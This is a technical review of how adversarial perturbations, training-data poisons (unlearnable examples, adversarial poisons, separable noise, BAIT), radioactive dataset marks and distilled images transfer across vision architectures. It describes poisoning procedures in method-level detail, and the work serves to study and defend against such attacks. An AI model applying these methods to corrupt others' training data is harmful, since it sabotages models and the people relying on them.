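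The fine-tuning objective also seems to matter. The encoders FARE and SimCLIP were fine-tuned without labels or text, while TeCoA was fine-tuned with text. Transfer between FARE and SimCLIP was nearly twice as high as between either of them and TeCoA.

Wang and colleagues report their highest transfer rates for purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier receives it. Perturbations made through one purifier succeeded in 80.4% of cases on average, including against the classifier without a purifier. The same ResNet-50 classified the images every time, so this result is important for security but isn't evidence that separately trained classifiers share features. Success still depended on the purifier. Perturbations made through a simple averaging filter succeeded in only 7.4% of cases against DiffPure, a purifier based on a diffusion model, compared with 63.6% for those made through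 another diffusion purifier.

### Whether robust training makes models alike

These results might suggest that robust training leads every network to the same solution. Jones and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2022, that robust networks for a given task learn similar representations regardless of architecture or initialization. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this idea on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10.

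One of their four measures was linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let R be a table of one model's responses, with a row for each image and a column for each unit in its second-to-last layer, and let R′ be the same table for another model. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / ( ‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖ )

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of responses differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale. It therefore compares how the models arrange the images relative to one another, and needs no match between individual units.

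On ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness. On the other two datasets, the only measure that rose significantly for ordinary images was the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. As robustness increased, pairs of models agreed less often on the label of an ordinary image. Klabunde and colleagues traced much of this to the last layer. When they replaced the last layer of the robust ImageNet models with a newly trained one, agreement rose above that of standard models, except for some pairs that included a weak ResNet-18.

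They got a more consistent result with inverted images. To make one, they adjusted a photograph until a model represented it like another photograph, the target. Ilyas and colleagues copied a source's features in much the same way. Springer and colleagues ran a similar test but limited the size of the adjustment, while this test had no limit. If a second model relies on different patterns, it will not represent the inverted image like the target. Similarity between models on these images rose with robustness on all three datasets. So robust training seems to bring models closer in which patterns they respond to, but not in how they turn those patterns into labels.

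### Near-zero similarity alongside high transfer

Wang and colleagues measured overlap more directly, by comparing which pixels each model is sensitive to. Their adversarial sensitivity map takes the gradient of the loss for an unperturbed image and replaces each value with

- 0, if its size is at most 0.00001
- +1, if it is larger than that and positive
- −1, if it is larger than that and negative

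The similarity of two models is the average cosine between their maps over 100 images. It was near zero between standard classifiers and between standard and robust ones. It was clearly positive between robust classifiers, whose maps concentrated on the object in the picture.

The near-zero similarity between standard classifiers seems to conflict with the idea that they share brittle features. The maps also seem inconsistent with the experiment by Springer and colleagues, in which targeted transfer between standard networks reached 77.9%. The choice of attack explains much of the discrepancy. The table shows the average transfer that Wang and colleagues measured from the same standard ResNet-50 to three other standard networks. The OPS attack transforms the input while it builds the perturbation.

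| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

I think OPS succeeds because it finds patterns that the networks share and that simpler attacks mostly miss. Wang and colleagues reasonably warn that, at a perturbation limit of 16/255, an untargeted attack may succeed merely by damaging the image. Damage can't be the whole explanation, though, because both attacks had the same limit. OPS also produced one chosen label out of 1,000 for 11.7% of images, which damage alone would rarely do.

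Averaging a model's gradient over transformed versions of an image could reveal a pattern it shares with another model. Suppose the shared pattern makes up 5% of the squared length of each model's gradient, and the rest is unrelated. The cosine between the gradients is then 0.05, which looks like zero on most charts. Suppose also that the shared part stays the same under each transformation while the rest changes independently. Averaging the source model's gradient over 20 transformed versions then cuts the squared length of the unrelated part to a twentieth, and the cosine with the other model's gradient rises to 0.16. Crawford and colleagues found that non-transferring perturbations rarely survive random flips and crops, which makes the second assumption plausible, though real gradients will not separate so neatly into shared and unrelated parts.

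A large perturbation can transfer even if its cosine with the receiving model's gradient is small. If that model behaves roughly linearly and its boundary is a distance d away, a perturbation of length ℓ crosses the boundary when the cosine is at least d/ℓ. Changing every value of an ImageNet image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 24, so if the boundary is 0.5 away, the cosine has to be at least about 0.02. At 4/255, the length is about 6 and the cosine has to be at least about 0.08. This fits the steep drop in transfer between the two limits.

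Transfer also depends on the loss the attack optimizes. Springer and colleagues got their 77.9% rate by raising the source's raw score for the target label. With the ordinary loss, whose gradient becomes small once the source is confident, the rate fell to 40.5% for the same pair of networks, and from 3.9% to 0.8% for ViT.

The dataset and the choice of models explain more of the difference. The four standard classifiers that Wang and colleagues compared all had different architectures, so their near-zero similarity doesn't show how similar networks are when they differ only in random seed, as Nakkiran's did. Nakkiran's networks also had only ten possible labels. The maps discard information because they mark barely sensitive and very sensitive pixels the same way. The fixed threshold is another problem. The loss gradient shrinks as a model becomes more confident, so a confident model will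 have more zeros in its map.

The two findings are compatible. Standard networks mostly differ in how they respond to tiny changes in a given image, but they share a small part of that response, which a good attack can isolate and a large perturbation can exploit. It is less clear how brittle the shared part is, because whether a feature counts as robust depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. Some features that a 16/255 attack changes would count as robust at 4/255.

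### Which measure predicts transfer

One could use any of these similarity measures to predict whether a perturbation will transfer. None of the studies compares them as predictors on the same pairs of models, but their results rule out some of the simpler choices.

Agreement between models on ordinary images is a poor guide to transfer when their robustness varies. Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement falls as models become more robust, while Awad and colleagues found the strongest transfer between robust models. CKA and similar scores rise with robustness on ImageNet, but not reliably on other datasets. A more basic problem is that two models can arrange unperturbed images in the same way internally and still react differently to small changes to those images. Klabunde and colleagues recommend treating similarity scores as exploratory and checking them against the models' behaviour.

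Similarity between sensitivity maps is a more relevant measure, and it correctly separates pairs of robust classifiers from other pairs at a perturbation limit of 4/255. It fails at 16/255 when the source is robust and the receiver is standard. The maps of such pairs have almost nothing in common, yet the robust Swin-B's perturbations fooled standard networks on most images. No symmetric score can predict this kind of transfer, because it works much better from robust to standard networks than in the other direction.

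The most promising measure is the cosine that Springer and colleagues computed by matching one model's responses and then checking another's. It can differ depending on which model is matched, and it uses perturbations of the relevant size. Calculated from their published figures for the standard source, the rank correlation between this cosine and targeted transfer is about 0.47 across the ten receiving models. It is 0.77 without CLIP, whose cosine is high regardless. Comparing changes in cosine with changes in transfer avoids the need to exclude CLIP. The models whose cosine rose most when the source became slightly robust also tended to gain most in transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.66. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so this is encouraging but far from settled.

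This measure is also nearly a transfer test itself, because it requires making perturbations with the source model and giving them to the receiving model. It could serve as a small trial before a larger attack, but it can't independently explain why the attack transfers. It has been checked only against prediction transfer. The five-architecture comparison by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that training transfer would follow the same order, but all five networks learned from labels. The results of Li and colleagues are a good reason to check the learning objective before computing any similarity score.

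## Added patterns that carry because they are easy to learn

In most of the experiments so far, the perturbation came from a trained classifier, so it could contain patterns that other classifiers had also learned. The shared-feature explanation is harder to apply when a faint pattern added to correctly labelled training images changes what many architectures learn. Some of these patterns come from a random number generator and don't appear in any photograph, so no model could have learned them from real data.

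### Noise that lowers the loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted people to be able to publish photographs that would be useless for training. An ordinary attack raises a model's loss, but their error-minimising noise lowers it. If the loss on an image is already close to zero, the gradient is too, and the network learns little from that image. The noise δ and the source model's weights θ both minimise the same loss:

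min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no value of δ larger than 8/255

The procedure alternates between the two minimisations.

1. Train a source model for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent to move each pixel in whichever direction lowers the loss on the true label.
3. Repeat until the source model's error falls below a chosen threshold.

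The noise can differ for every image, or all images of a class can have the same pattern. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to make both kinds for CIFAR-10, then trained four architectures on the altered images. When trained on clean images, these networks classified 91% to 95% of clean test photographs correctly. Per-image noise cut this to between 18.9% and 29.0%, and class patterns cut it to between 13.5% and 16.9%.

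Random noise that differed from image to image had little effect. A single random pattern for each class stopped the network from learning, although ending training early largely prevented this. So even in this first paper, a pattern did not have to come from a trained model to disrupt learning.

The noise must also cover nearly every image. When Huang and colleagues added per-image noise to 80% of the images, a ResNet-18 reached 86.9% accuracy, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached when trained on only the clean 20%. A network that can't fit all its labels using the noise has to learn about the visible objects as well.

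### Adversarial examples with their true labels

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used ordinary adversarial perturbations instead. They trained a source model on clean images, attacked every training image with 250 steps of projected gradient descent, and kept the true labels. In a class-targeted version, they perturbed all the images in a class towards the same other class. This resembles the permuted dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, except that a dog perturbed towards "cat" keeps the label "dog".

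With the added patterns limited to 8/255 and a ResNet-18 as the source, the accuracy of five architectures on clean CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 92–95% to 6.1–11.0%. Random noise of the same size left a ResNet-18 at 90.5%. On ImageNet, the class-targeted version cut accuracy from 66.6% to 1.45%.

Fowl and colleagues also tested 25 pairings of five source architectures with five receiving architectures, and accuracy never exceeded 23.8%. Sharing an architecture with the source made no consistent difference. For example, a VGG19 scored 20.9% on perturbations made with another VGG19, but 11.0% on those made with a ResNet-18.

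### Marks that reveal a training set

The patterns in *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) are meant instead to let the owner of a dataset find out whether someone trained on it, while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. The owner needs a trained marking network, which is the source model. The method works as follows, where φ(x) is the output of the marking network's second-to-last layer for image x.

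1. Choose a random direction u of length 1 in the space of these outputs for each class.
2. Adjust each image slightly so that its output moves along its class's direction. The adjusted image x′ minimises −(φ(x′) − φ(x))·u plus penalties for changing the pixels and the outputs too much.
3. After someone trains a new network, use unmarked images to fit a linear map from its second-to-last layer to the marking network's.
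4. Use the map to compare the new network's weights for each class with that class's direction.

If the new network never trained on marked images, the cosine between its weights and u has mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of outputs. For a ResNet-18, which has 512 outputs, the cosine typically differs from 0 by about 0.04 by chance. Combining the evidence from ImageNet's 1,000 classes can reveal a small excess over chance.

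Sablayrolles and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to mark images, then trained other architectures from scratch. When they marked 1% of the training images, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was about 10⁻⁷ for a ResNet-50, 10⁻⁵ for a DenseNet-121 and 0.007 for a VGG-16. At 2%, it was about 3 × 10⁻⁵ even for the VGG-16. For two networks trained on unmarked images, the probabilities were 0.15 and 0.51, which is consistent with chance. The mark also passed to a network trained on the outputs of a marked network.

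Shared features play a limited part here. The direction for each class is random, so it has no natural connection with that class. But the direction has to be made up of features the marking network has already learned, and the detection test depends on a linear map being able to relate the two networks' features.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. A source model generates instructions and answers with a watermark, a pattern absent from ordinary text that makes a pseudo-random quarter of the vocabulary more likely at each step. A pre-trained language model fine-tuned on this text acquires a detectable trace of the watermark.

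### Patterns that a linear classifier can separate

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for a property shared by the accuracy-lowering patterns. They fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone, giving each one its image's label. It fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise and of the targeted adversarial perturbations, and 91.5% of the untargeted ones. A linear classifier fitted only 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 images. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) uses this gap to detect altered datasets.

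Yu and colleagues concluded that the patterns are shortcuts, meaning simple rules that fit the training labels but fail on new images. To test this, they made separable noise without a source model or photographs. They assigned each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew points around that corner, stretched each coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and scaled the result down. Making this noise took seconds, and it worked about as well as the optimised noise.

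*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) extended this by using a linear classifier as the source. The table compares the methods on two receiving architectures that all four papers tested. It gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, with the accuracy of the matching network trained on clean images in brackets.

| Pattern added to the training images | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
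|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, per image | 19.9% (94.8%) | 20.3% (95.0%) |
| Error-minimising, per class | 16.4% (95.0%) | 14.7% (95.1%) |
| Adversarial, untargeted | 6.3% (94.6%) | 7.2% (94.9%) |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 7.3% (94.6%) | 6.2% (94.9%) |
| Random but separable | 13.5% (94.7%) | 10.6% (95.0%) |
| Made with a linear classifier | 12.8% (92.1%) | 17.7% (93.5%) |

All six patterns carry to a DenseNet-121, which was not the source model for any of them. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) also reports that a newer kind of noise lowers accuracy on every architecture tested.

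The linear classifier result is less clear evidence for ease of learning than it looks. Liu, Chen and Zhang train the classifier on real images, find a pattern that it assigns to an image's true class, and subtract that pattern from the image. This pushes the image away from its true class, much as an adversarial perturbation against a linear model would. Deep networks may share some of the linear model's features, so the change may carry to them for that reason rather than because it is easy to learn. This concern does not apply to the random noise.

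A test by Yu and colleagues shows that linear separability is not sufficient for such an attack, although they describe it as sufficient. When they left out the step that stretches coordinates into patches, the noise was still linearly separable, but networks trained with random crops and flips learned the real task well. A shift of a few pixels scrambles fine noise but leaves most of an 8-by-8 patch in place.

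Linear separability isn't necessary either. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) introduces noise in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of nearby values, with different weights for each class. Generating this noise requires no source model or data. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that a linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of the noise, compared with 53.9% of clean images. The noise still prevents networks from learning the task. A small convolutional filter with the right weights can detect such a pattern anywhere in an image.

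So how easy a pattern is to learn depends on the network, the training procedure and whatever else predicts the labels. This explanation can become circular, just as the one based on shared features can. If "easy" only means that networks learned the pattern, calling it easy explains nothing. Linear separability was a useful independent measure of ease, but it gives the wrong answer in both of these cases.

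### Where the two explanations disagree

The ease-of-learning explanation needs only the last of the shared-feature explanation's three premises, that a new model learns whatever predicts its labels. According to this explanation, a pattern carries because any network can learn it easily, whether or not any model had learned it before, so the two explanations make different predictions.

| Test | Pattern made of shared features | Pattern that is only easy to learn |
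|---|---|---|
| Add the pattern to inputs of a network trained on clean images | The network favours a particular class | No more effect than similar noise |
| Give clean images to a network trained on the pattern | Systematic confusions, possibly below chance | Roughly guessing |
| Train on the pattern with the source model's label | The student learns the real task | The student does not |
| Train a network that already has good features | The pattern keeps its effect | The visible object may be easier to use |

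Prediction transfer for random patterns can be calculated without an experiment. Suppose someone adds one of ten random class patterns to a photograph and gives it to a network trained on clean images. Because the patterns were assigned to classes at random, whatever label the network chooses has a one-in-ten chance of matching the pattern's class. Averaged over all assignments, prediction transfer is exactly 10%. Yet networks trained on such patterns learn to rely on them almost completely, so a signal can show strong training transfer across architectures with no prediction transfer beyond chance to clean-trained models.

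*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) shows that a network can learn to rely on an added pattern and almost ignore the visible object. In one of its datasets, each class has its own pattern of four randomly coloured patches. A network trained on this dataset correctly classified 99.99% of new images when they had the matching pattern, but only 0.25% when they had the next class's pattern.

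The evidence from radioactive marks is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Sablayrolles and colleagues compared networks' losses on marked and unmarked images. When well under a fifth of the training images had marks, the losses were lower on unmarked images. For networks with little training on the mark, it was a slight disturbance and did not help them recognise the class.

No one seems to have reported the experiment that would decide between the two explanations for error-minimising noise. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report adding one class's noise to another class's images and testing a network trained on clean images on the result. Both explanations predict low accuracy after training on the noise, so that finding can't distinguish them.

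### Adversarial perturbations fit both explanations

A network that has learned only an irrelevant shortcut should score about 10% on clean CIFAR-10 images, the same as guessing. The ResNet-18 trained by Fowl and colleagues scored 6.3%. With 10,000 test images, chance alone would rarely shift the score more than about 0.6 points, so the network must have learned something systematically wrong.

After training on images of dogs perturbed towards "cat" but labelled "dog", a network classified real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found that the trained networks' mistakes matched the attack's pairing of original and target classes. An arbitrary pattern would not cause these mistakes, because the clean test images don't contain it. The perturbations must have included patterns that occur in real cats.

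Changing the labels gives further evidence. A ResNet-18 trained on perturbed images, each with the label that the source model gave it, reached 79.0% accuracy on clean images. In another test, Fowl and colleagues removed every image that had originally shown a cat. The new network could still recognise real cats because it had learned from images of other objects perturbed towards "cat".

Some of this accuracy may come from copying the source model's decisions, as in Wallace's experiments. Fowl and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 source model to label photographs of house numbers, then trained new networks on the labeled photographs. Depending on the architecture, these networks classified 30% to 41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is well above chance but far below the accuracy with perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

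The choice of source also matters, and simplicity alone doesn't obviously explain why. Perturbations made with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 left new networks with 77.7% to 85.6% accuracy. This matches what Ilyas and colleagues found with a robust source, whose features barely change under small perturbations.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for useful features in the trained networks by training a new last layer on 5,000 clean images while keeping the other layers fixed. An untrained ResNet-18 reached 36.0% accuracy with this method. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations reached at most 70.0%, and those trained on error-minimising noise reached 39.6% for per-image noise and 34.1% for class patterns.

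The score clearly separates the two optimised signals, but it is not a general test for natural features. Random class patterns gave 66.8%, nearly as much as adversarial perturbations. With random patterns, the useful features came from the visible objects, which the network began to learn before it started using the pattern. Those features got worse as training went on, while the features learned from adversarial perturbations kept improving.

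Adversarial perturbations are therefore easy to learn and made partly of patterns that other models use. Linear separability is compatible with the shared-feature explanation of the mislabelled datasets. It helps explain why a student learns the perturbations easily, while shared features explain why learning them helps with real photographs.

### Networks that start with useful features

Most of these experiments used networks trained from random weights, but people often start from a pre-trained network. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of noise on networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on altered CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Game-based noise comes from a later method that treats the noise-maker and the trainer as opponents.

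| Pattern | ResNet-18, random start | ResNet-18, pre-trained | DenseNet-121, random start | DenseNet-121, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.4% | 61.8% | 14.7% | 63.3% |
| Random but separable | 13.5% | 54.2% | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Game-based | 13.3% | 23.2% | 13.7% | 72.3% |
| New method, BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% | 10.1% | 20.3% |

With clean images, the pre-trained networks reached 84.1% and 87.2%. The older patterns still harmed them somewhat, but much less than they harmed networks with random starting weights. The ease-of-learning explanation predicts this difference, because a pre-trained network already has features that distinguish the visible objects and can fit the labels without relying on the added pattern.

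The two sets of figures may not be fully comparable, because the random-start results for error-minimising noise are identical to those that Huang and colleagues published in 2021, and the pre-trained networks used a low learning rate. A better-controlled experiment replaced a pre-trained ResNet-18's layers with random ones, step by step. Accuracy after training on the altered images fell steadily as more layers were replaced.

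When Li, Xu and colleagues made error-minimising noise with a pre-trained source model, the pre-trained ResNet-18 still reached 59.8% accuracy, so the source's lack of pre-training doesn't fully explain why the noise fails. Transformers resisted the older patterns even more strongly, and some kept over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one kind of noise made through a ResNet-18. But these transformers were all pre-trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their resistance comes from the architecture.

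BAIT restores most of the effect by making patterns that override the visible object. It alternates between training the source network on correctly labelled images with their class patterns added and changing those patterns. To change the "cat" pattern, for example, it adds the pattern to images of other classes and adjusts it until the source network classifies them as cats. The resulting patterns also worked on networks with different pre-training, leaving a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100 at 20.6%. They might work because they use features that pre-trained networks share, or because they are so easy to learn that networks rely on them even without shared features. Testing BAIT's patterns on a network fine-tuned only on clean images would help distinguish between these explanations.

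Adversarial perturbations with their true labels are the most informative case missing from this comparison. If they work mainly through features that a pre-trained network already has, pre-training should weaken them less than it weakens random patterns. If they work mainly because they are simple, pre-training should weaken both about equally. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) fine-tunes pre-trained networks with different layers frozen, which could sharpen the test. A frozen layer can't learn to detect a new pattern, so any remaining effect must rely on existing features.

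## Distilled images under the same two tests

Dataset distillation replaces the photographs entirely, whereas an added pattern changes what a network learns from them. A network trained on distilled images can therefore learn the task only from pixels optimised through a source model. If part of that signal is useful only to the source model, other networks should learn less from it.

### Optimising images through a network's gradients

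Gradient matching is a common method for finding synthetic images that would change a network's weights in the same direction as real photographs do.

1. Give a network random weights and choose a few starting images for each class, which can be photographs or noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the weights on photographs of one class.
3. Compute the same gradient on the synthetic images of that class.
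4. Adjust the synthetic pixels to bring the second gradient closer to the first.
5. Repeat for the other classes, and for networks with other weights.

If S_c stands for the synthetic images of class c and T_c for its photographs, the method adjusts the pixels to minimise

E[ Σ_c Σ_l ( 1 − cos( ∇_l L(θ, S_c), ∇_l L(θ, T_c) ) ) ]

Here ∇_l is the gradient for the weights in layer l, and E averages over the network's possible weights θ. Each term is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Step 4 requires the derivative of a gradient because it computes how each pixel affects the change in the weights.

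Trajectory matching starts two copies of a network from the same weights, trains one on the synthetic images and the other on photographs, and adjusts the synthetic pixels until the copies end up with similar weights.

Unlike an adversarial attack, which changes a finished network's answer, distillation changes what a network learns. It doesn't limit the size of the changes to the pixels, so their values can fall outside the range possible in a photograph. A distilled version of CIFAR-10 often has only ten images per class, whereas the mislabelled CIFAR-10 datasets spread a faint bias over 50,000 photographs. A network can fit the labels of those 100 distilled images in many ways, so a receiving network may not fit them the way the source did.

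### Networks trained on photographs recognise the images

In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured prediction transfer for CIFAR-10 sets made with four methods: gradient matching, trajectory matching, backpropagation through time and distribution matching. Backpropagation through time trains a network on the synthetic images for many steps, then works backwards through those steps to find which pixel changes would lower the network's loss on photographs. Distribution matching gives synthetic images and photographs similar average features in networks with random weights.

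Four architectures trained on photographs recognised the distilled images well. The researchers followed one of them, a three-layer convolutional network called ConvNet, throughout its training. It eventually classified 100% of the images from trajectory matching and backpropagation through time correctly, but its accuracy on images from gradient matching and distribution matching levelled off at around 70% to 80%.

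These rates are far above chance, but the starting images may account for some of them. Yang and colleagues began backpropagation through time from real photographs, so a network might recognise what remains of the original. That can't fully explain a score of 100%, because a ConvNet trained on all of CIFAR-10 classifies only 84.8% of ordinary test photographs correctly (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Generative Dataset Distillation Based on Self-Knowledge Distillation*). The network probably hadn't memorised the starting photographs either, since it reached 100% before finishing one pass through its training set. The optimisation must therefore have strengthened the evidence for each class. For the methods that score 70% to 80%, what remains of the photographs could in principle explain the whole result, if those sets also started from real images. Testing the same networks on the starting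 images would show whether it does.

High prediction transfer is also weaker evidence of shared brittle features for distilled images than for adversarial perturbations. An attack limited to 8/255 can change robust features only slightly. Distillation can produce a large, clear pattern that any classifier would recognise, so networks may agree on a distilled image without sharing brittle features.

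### Ten images per class on other architectures

Training transfer is much less even. Li, Li and colleagues collected results on four architectures for CIFAR-10 sets with ten images per class. The table gives the trained networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The first three rows use fixed sets of images, and the last uses the group's own method, which trains an image generator.

| Method | ConvNet | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
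|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching with random image changes | 52.1% | 43.2% | 42.8% | 35.9% |
| Trajectory matching | 64.3% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| FRePo | 65.5% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 61.9% |
| Generator matched through several networks | 68.2% | 69.2% | 69.9% | 69.6% |

Training images distilled by trajectory matching, the newer method, raised ConvNet's accuracy by 12.2 points over those distilled by gradient matching. The gains were smaller for VGG11 (7.1 points) and ResNet-18 (3.6), and AlexNet lost 1.7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

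AlexNet's score on the trajectory-matched set is 30.1 points below ConvNet's, but some architectures may learn poorly from any 100 images. The right control is each architecture's accuracy after training on ten random photographs per class. Li, Li and colleagues report only one such figure, 26.0%, apparently for ConvNet. All the networks in the table beat it, but AlexNet's own baseline could be higher or lower.

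The FRePo results show that AlexNet can reach 61.9% from ten synthetic images per class, so a general weakness on tiny datasets could explain at most 2.4 points of its 30.1-point shortfall. Similarly, it could explain at most 4.9 of the 14.0 points that VGG11 loses and 6.6 of the 17.9 that ResNet-18 loses. These limits are approximate because the figures come from several papers whose training settings may differ, but most of the gap seems to come from the trajectory-matched images rather than the networks trained on them.

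The last row suggests a remedy, which is to make the images using more than one network. Li, Li and colleagues compared synthetic images with photographs through a network drawn at random from a ConvNet and two ResNets. VGG11 and AlexNet did as well as ConvNet, although neither was in that pool. Similarly, attacks on several ImageNet classifiers at once transferred better, because a pattern has to work on all of them to survive. The comparison with the other rows is not quite fair, because a generator can keep producing new images during training.

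### Why recognising the images is easier than learning from them

Ordinary photographs show much the same asymmetry. A well-trained ConvNet recognises about 85% of them, but a new one trained on only 100 reaches 26.0% accuracy. A trained network can recognise an image by finding one pattern it already uses, whereas a network learning the task from 100 images must find most of the patterns it will need and prefer them to the many other rules that fit the same labels. Recognition therefore does little to explain how training on a distilled set instead of photographs raises ConvNet's accuracy from 26.0% to 64.3%.

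Part of the answer is that distilled images contain details no photograph has. A network trained on images distilled by backpropagation through time reached 58% accuracy, but this fell to 44% when Yang and colleagues moved the out-of-range pixel values back into the normal range. They also found that, with some methods, adding 2 to 50 real photographs per class to ten distilled images made the network worse, although adding photographs to ten real ones helped greatly. Distilled images seem to work best under the conditions they were optimised for.

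Yang and colleagues argue that distilled images mainly contain what a network learns early in training. Their first evidence comes from comparing networks of similar accuracy. They trained 520 networks on random subsets containing 0.5% to 5% of the photographs, and kept those whose accuracy was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on distilled images. They also trained networks on all the photographs and stopped them early, after 35 to 130 steps depending on the distillation method. For all four methods, the network trained on distilled images agreed more often with the early-stopped networks than with those trained on subsets.

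The timing of recognition supports the same conclusion. As ConvNet trained on photographs, its accuracy on the distilled images stopped improving after about 150 steps, while its accuracy on real test images continued to rise. What it learned after that did not improve its recognition of the distilled images.

A third test measured how sharply the loss on the distilled images bends as the weights change. For backpropagation through time and trajectory matching, this curvature rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero within 300 steps. By then, a network trained on photographs would have little left to learn from those images. For gradient matching and distribution matching, the measure fluctuated too much to support a conclusion.

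If most architectures learn similar simple patterns first, that explains why they all recognise the distilled images, but not why some learn much more from them than others. This is probably because the pixels also reflect how the source network's weights move while it learns those patterns. AlexNet has different layers, so the same images move its weights in ways the distillation didn't optimise for.

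Yang and colleagues removed one distilled image at a time, retrained the network, and recorded which test photographs then had a higher loss. Removing one image mainly affected yellow cars, and removing another mainly affected parked planes. Each image's effects were still fairly similar when the researchers replaced the other 99 distilled images with 100 photographs. So a network can learn a natural pattern from a distilled image without the rest of its set, although all these networks had the same architecture.

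### One image per class for pre-trained models

Large pre-trained models reduce the number of things that can differ in training. Instead of training a whole network, a user can keep the model's weights fixed and train only a linear classifier, called a probe, on its output features. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, adapted gradient matching to this setting. If φ(x) is the model's output for image x, each step draws a random linear classifier W and adjusts the synthetic images S to reduce

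1 − cos( ∂L(W φ(S)) / ∂W , ∂L(W φ(T)) / ∂W )

where T is a batch of photographs from all the classes. The step compares only the gradients for W, but works backwards through the fixed model to reach the pixels.

The random classifier turns out to matter little. In *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, Xia, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that with C classes, a random W gives each class an average probability of 1/C. With equal numbers of images per class, the part of the gradient that belongs to class c is then, on average,

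(C − 1)/C² · ( average φ over the other classes − average φ over class c )

The method therefore searches for images whose features differ from one another the same way the photographs' class averages do. When Xia and colleagues replaced the random classifier with this formula, average accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points.

The formula refers only to the source model's features. An image can match them by looking like its class, or by containing a pattern that produces those features only in the source model. The images that Ilyas and colleagues adjusted to copy a robust network's features could also match them in either way.

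Cazenavette and colleagues used CLIP, DINO-v2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3, four models that learned without class labels. All four were vision transformers of the same standard size, so the experiment mostly tests differences in pre-training rather than architecture. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on one image per class of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training images | CLIP probe | DINO-v2 probe | EVA-02 probe | MoCo-v3 probe |
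|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled through CLIP | 84.9% | 80.8% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Distilled through DINO-v2 | 77.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Distilled through EVA-02 | 75.5% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 67.7% |
| Distilled through MoCo-v3 | 65.6% | 86.6% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Random photographs | 56.6% | 74.8% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| All photographs | 92.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% | 89.4% |

Most of these images are clearly portable. For a CLIP probe, CLIP's own images improve on random photographs by 28.3 points, and the DINO-v2 images improve on them by 20.4. But for MoCo-v3, the CLIP images are no better than random photographs. The result was similar on the full ImageNet, where a MoCo-v3 probe scored 39.5% with CLIP's images and 38.8% with random photographs.

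A weakness in MoCo-v3 does not explain this failure. Xia and colleagues report a stricter baseline, in which the source model selects the photograph closest to the average of each class. With photographs selected by CLIP, the MoCo-v3 probe scored 74.7%. CLIP's selection of typical photographs therefore carries over to MoCo-v3, even though the pixels optimised through CLIP do not. Distilled images beat photographs selected by the same source model in eight of the 12 pairs of different models. They did worse from CLIP to DINO-v2, from EVA-02 to MoCo-v3, and in both directions between CLIP and MoCo-v3.

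### Fine patterns that help only the source

The results in the table depend on several measures that stop the images from fitting the source too closely. Cazenavette and colleagues build each image as a pyramid, a sum of layers from a single pixel up to 256 by 256 pixels, and optimise the coarsest layers first. They also adjust the colours in a form that removes the usual correlations between red, green and blue, and they randomly flip, crop and add noise to the images at each step. The next table shows the ImageNet-100 results, averaged over the four sources, when they left out one measure at a time.

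| Method | Probe on the source | Probes on the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| Without the colour adjustment | 86.5% | 76.4% |
| Without the pyramid | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| Without random changes | 68.6% | 33.3% |

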